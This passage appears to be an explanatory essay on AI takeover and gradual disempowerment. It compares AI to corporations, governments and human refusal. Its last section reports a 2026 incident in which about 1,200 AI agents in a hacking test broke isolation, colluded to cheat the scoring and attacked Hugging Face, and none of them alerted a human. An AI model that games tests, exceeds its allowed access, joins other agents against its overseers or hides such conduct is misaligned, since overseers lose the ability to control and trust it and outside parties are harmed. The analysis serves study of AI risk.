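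But the level of ability needed to overpower humanity may rise too. A modern soldier is far better armed than any of the 168 men Pizarro took to Cajamarca, yet he could not conquer a city by himself, because his opponents also have modern weapons. People might likewise get better at controlling AI and use some systems to monitor others. That would work only if human defences improved quickly enough and the monitoring systems did not side with those they monitored.

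### From corporations to governments

Others accept the comparison with corporations but draw the opposite conclusion. A commenter on *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case*, a forum copy of Grace's essay, suggested that people terrified of AI might say that huge corporations scare them almost as much. On this view, the harm organisations already do is an early warning about AI, or even the more urgent problem.

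*Governments pose larger risks than corporations* argues that Grace chose the wrong organisations. The most powerful human organisations are governments, and some have built nuclear arsenals that came close to being used. Corporations may look harmless partly because governments don't let them have such weapons. In the essay's thought experiment, people from another Earth, where no organisation is larger than a family, ask whether it would be safe to form bigger ones. Telling them only about corporations would be misleading.

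The English East India Company supports this argument, because it behaved like a conquering state when no government stopped it. By the early nineteenth century it had an army of about 200,000 and ruled much of India. It kept collecting taxes during the Bengal famine of 1769–70, which killed between one and ten million people, and in 1771 it collected more than it had in 1768. Parliament gradually brought the company under control and took over its territories in 1858.

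Whether governments have a reassuring record is harder to say. The essay notes that none has ever ruled everybody or lasted for ever, but thinks it plausible, though not probable, that new technology could change both. The absence of a nuclear war is also weaker evidence than it seems. The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, have both had nuclear weapons since 1949. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 per cent every year, the chance of getting through 77 years without one would still have been

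0.99⁷⁷ ≈ 0.46.

The record therefore fits a risk that most people would find unacceptable.

### What employees will refuse to do

Both conclusions depend on what the people inside an organisation will do. In his Arbital entry on corporations, Yudkowsky accepts that tobacco companies have acted like psychopaths towards the outside world, but notes that they are made up of people who might balk at being turned into paperclips. He can imagine a board of directors ending up in a position where it destroys everyone, including its own members, but he doesn't think companies normally behave this way.

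Employees also have interests of their own. An employee who arranged the murder of a rival company's chief executive would risk prison, while the employer would get much of the benefit. Managers may pass up a profit because they fear being sued or are lazy. A company also has to deal with governments, trading partners and other companies whose members think as fast as its own. Yudkowsky expects a powerful AI system to be free of most of these restraints.

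The tobacco industry shows how much harm people will do before they refuse. In December 1953, the heads of the main American cigarette companies met in New York to plan a response to research linking smoking with cancer, and they then spent heavily on casting doubt on that research. In 1963, the chief lawyer of one company, Brown & Williamson, wrote privately that nicotine was addictive, but in 1994 seven tobacco executives told Congress that they believed it was not. Smoking killed about 100 million people in the twentieth century, including R. J. Reynolds Jr., whose father had founded the company that makes Camel cigarettes.

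Nobody in these companies had to choose between keeping a job and killing everyone. The deaths came decades later, mostly among strangers who had chosen to smoke. Yudkowsky's claim still holds, but employees protect people only from harm that the employees would find intolerable, and those at these companies tolerated a great deal of harm.

Insiders did help to stop the deception, but it took more than forty years. In the 1990s Merrell Williams, who worked for a law firm that represented Brown & Williamson, copied thousands of pages of the company's documents, and Jeffrey Wigand, its former head of research, spoke out on television. A few people out of many thousands were enough to expose what the companies knew. In 1998 the largest companies agreed to pay 46 states more than $200 billion over 25 years.

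Conscience does not always stop people from killing, even when refusing is easy. In July 1942 the commander of a German police battalion told about 500 men that they were to shoot the Jews of Józefów, a village in Poland, and offered to excuse the older men who did not feel up to it. According to the historian Christopher Browning, only about a dozen accepted at first. The battalion murdered about 1,500 people that day. More men dropped out during the killing, but most carried on, and Browning thinks an important reason was that they did not want to let their comrades down.

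An organisation can also remove members who object. In 1959 China's defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote to Mao Zedong criticising the Great Leap Forward, a campaign that had taken peasants away from farming and led officials to report harvests that did not exist. Mao dismissed him and purged people with similar views. The famine killed at least 15 million people and perhaps more than 30 million. China's rivals did nothing to stop it, since another country's army can rarely rescue people from their own government.

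Nuclear weapons are the hardest case for Yudkowsky, because the people who handle them could die in the war they prepare for. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on American nuclear plans, wrote that in 1961 the military expected its main plan to kill about 600 million people, including some 100 million in allied countries, before any Soviet retaliation. Thousands of people helped prepare this plan. They would presumably have refused if it were certain to kill them and their families, but they knew they probably would not have to carry it out.

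However, human members may also have prevented such a war. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought a real attack would involve more missiles, so he correctly reported a false alarm. A system that passed on every warning automatically would have left the decision to his superiors, who would have had only minutes to make it.

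Refusal works best when nobody can replace the people who refuse. In August 1991, officers of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup they were meant to support collapsed. In Beijing two years earlier, General Xu Qinxian had refused to lead his troops against demonstrators. His superiors replaced him, and the army killed hundreds of people, perhaps thousands. A government with machines that could do the work of soldiers would hardly need to worry about either refusal.

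### When institutions no longer need people

An organisation run by people can still fail to serve people. The Foundation for American Innovation's *How Did Human Civilization Get Off the Ground?* (2024) argues that kings and pharaohs were as much a part of the system as the poorest peasants, because societies selected rulers who helped maintain order. A king who refused to raise an army might lose his throne to someone willing to raise one. Individuals' wishes affect what the whole society does through laws, markets and armies.

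Kulveit and colleagues explain that such systems have nevertheless done a good deal for people because the systems depend on them. Businesses need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers, which gives people some influence even if nobody in power cares about them. In February 1918, for example, when Britain had millions of men in uniform, Parliament gave the vote to nearly all men over 21.

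The "gradual disempowerment" argument is that AI could remove large collectives' dependence on their human members one part at a time. Companies would replace workers with AI because it is cheaper, and any company that refused would lose business to the others. Wages would fall as a share of income, so the economy would respond less to what ordinary people want to buy. Culture would change in a similar way as AI systems produced more of the news, entertainment and companionship. In the past, a custom that badly harmed the people who practised it tended to die out with them, but machines could go on spreading a harmful idea without suffering from it.

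The state comes to rely on taxes from automated companies, and on AI systems to administer its laws and police its streets. Strikes and protests then disrupt it less, so it has less reason to listen to the people who organise them.

These changes reinforce one another. Voters might ask the state to protect their incomes, but the richest companies might influence it more than voters do. People might organise against those companies, but they would have to do it through media that AI systems largely write. Kulveit and colleagues think people could permanently lose control, and perhaps die out, without a sudden leap in AI's abilities or an openly hostile system.

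*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes the end point of the economic part, where people have no paid work and cannot afford what they need to survive. It classes this risk as unintentional and caused by many agents rather than one, so making a single model safer would not be enough. Much of the work would be managing how AI enters society and ensuring that people's basic needs are met.

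*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the gradual accounts by Kulveit and colleagues and by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh for assuming that technological progress will continue without interruption while people lose their power. It might not, because companies whose customers had no wages would lose sales, and governments facing mass unemployment might fall or restrict AI. The process could therefore stop itself before it was complete, although a country that slowed down might fear falling behind one that did not.

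Grace gives another reason for doubt, which is that AI systems could do most of the work without acquiring much power. An AI system that sells its work may gain nothing from it, because its owners keep the money. It may also have no legal right to own property, and people may not trust it. But this would leave power only with the owners of AI, and a person without savings would have little reason to care whether he had lost his influence to a machine or to its owner. Hanson, who proposes insurance against job losses, recognises that most people today own very little of what would become valuable.

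One might also object that people are far better off than foragers were, even though they deal with companies that know much more than they do and sometimes cheat them. This is compatible with Kulveit and colleagues' argument, since those companies have needed human workers and customers.

Countries that depend on oil revenue offer a partial test. Kuwait's government takes no income tax from its citizens, yet provides them free health care and employs most of those who work. People can therefore do well under a state that does not depend on their taxes. But Kuwaitis had little power to object in May 2024, when the emir dissolved the elected parliament and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. Norway was already a democracy when it found large oil reserves in 1969, and has remained one.

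Norway's example suggests that institutions can outlast some of the conditions that produced them, which is a reason for people to secure their rights before AI takes over most work. But Norway still taxes its workers and conscripts its young people, so its example doesn't show what would happen in a state that needed neither workers' taxes nor conscripts.

### Twelve hundred agents without a human among them

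In July 2026 a large group formed that had no human members. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of AI agents to work on a test of hacking skills, and each agent was meant to be isolated from the others. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

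Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the messages and about 1,300 records of the agents’ actions and reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The researchers found that the agents were mainly trying to cheat on the test. The attack seems to have been an attempt to learn how a program would score the agents’ work.

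Nobody designed these agents to form an organisation, but they quickly developed some features of one. They divided up the work, appointed "owners" for shared projects and allowed one another to veto risky steps. When one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages so that others could check who had sent them. One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and the recipients often passed on parts of the work.

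Agents also took risks for the group that many employees would not take for a company. Some agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, so that others could use the results. "Recruiters" looked for agents with little time left and pressured those who hesitated. This weakens one of the restraints Yudkowsky described, that a company's members put their own interests first. But the sacrifice was often small, since many of these agents expected to fail anyway.

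The group was not very good at strategy. Within hours it found a way to cheat that would have worked, but it spent days trying to get round a further check that OpenAI had not switched on. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan, and went ahead when none did. Agents also overwrote each other's work and confidently announced theories that turned out to be wrong. Any employee who knew how the test was scored could have told the agents they were wasting their time, so the group was not instrumentally efficient by Yudkowsky's standard.

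Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face went beyond what they had been asked to do. One wrote in its reasoning, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 agents that had been in contact with the group for at least four hours beforehand, more than 90 per cent joined the attack. The investigators describe one agent that decided not to take part. Another had found the way into Hugging Face's systems but vetoed a plan to email a real researcher because it considered this manipulative.

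The harm was in no way comparable to the massacre at Józefów, but in both cases almost everyone went along with the group, so high participation does not clearly distinguish AI agents from people. The clearer difference came afterwards. A search of the records found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did. Some thought it was not their job, and others saw no way to do it. By contrast, some people at the tobacco companies eventually talked to outsiders, although the companies had kept their secrets for decades.

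Humans still ended the incident. Most of the agents stopped on 12 July, probably because something outside the group ended their runs, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. The incident supports a warning from AI Impacts that barriers which hold people may be less reliable for software, but it doesn't show that AI agents could defeat a determined human response.

It also does not show that the agents wanted power over people or would have joined in something much worse. The investigators were not allowed to study that question, or whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. They had six days at OpenAI, covered mainly the week from 7 to 13 July, and could not question the unreleased model behind most of the activity. They relied heavily on another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read the records. In a summary published the next day under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) estimates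 that GPT-5.6 Sol was itself responsible for about 5 per cent of the activity.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. One reader in a LessWrong discussion, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, refused to call the investigation independent for this reason, though they praised the investigators' work. Wijk and colleagues say they stand by their conclusions and that, except where they state otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions.

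Another reader asked for the name of the agent that refused, so that people could honour it as they honour Petrov. The agent told nobody outside, so its refusal did nothing to stop the attack. Developers could train agents to report such behaviour and give them an easy way to do so. Copies of a model tend to behave alike, so this training might make hundreds of agents willing to speak up, or it might fail in all of them at once.
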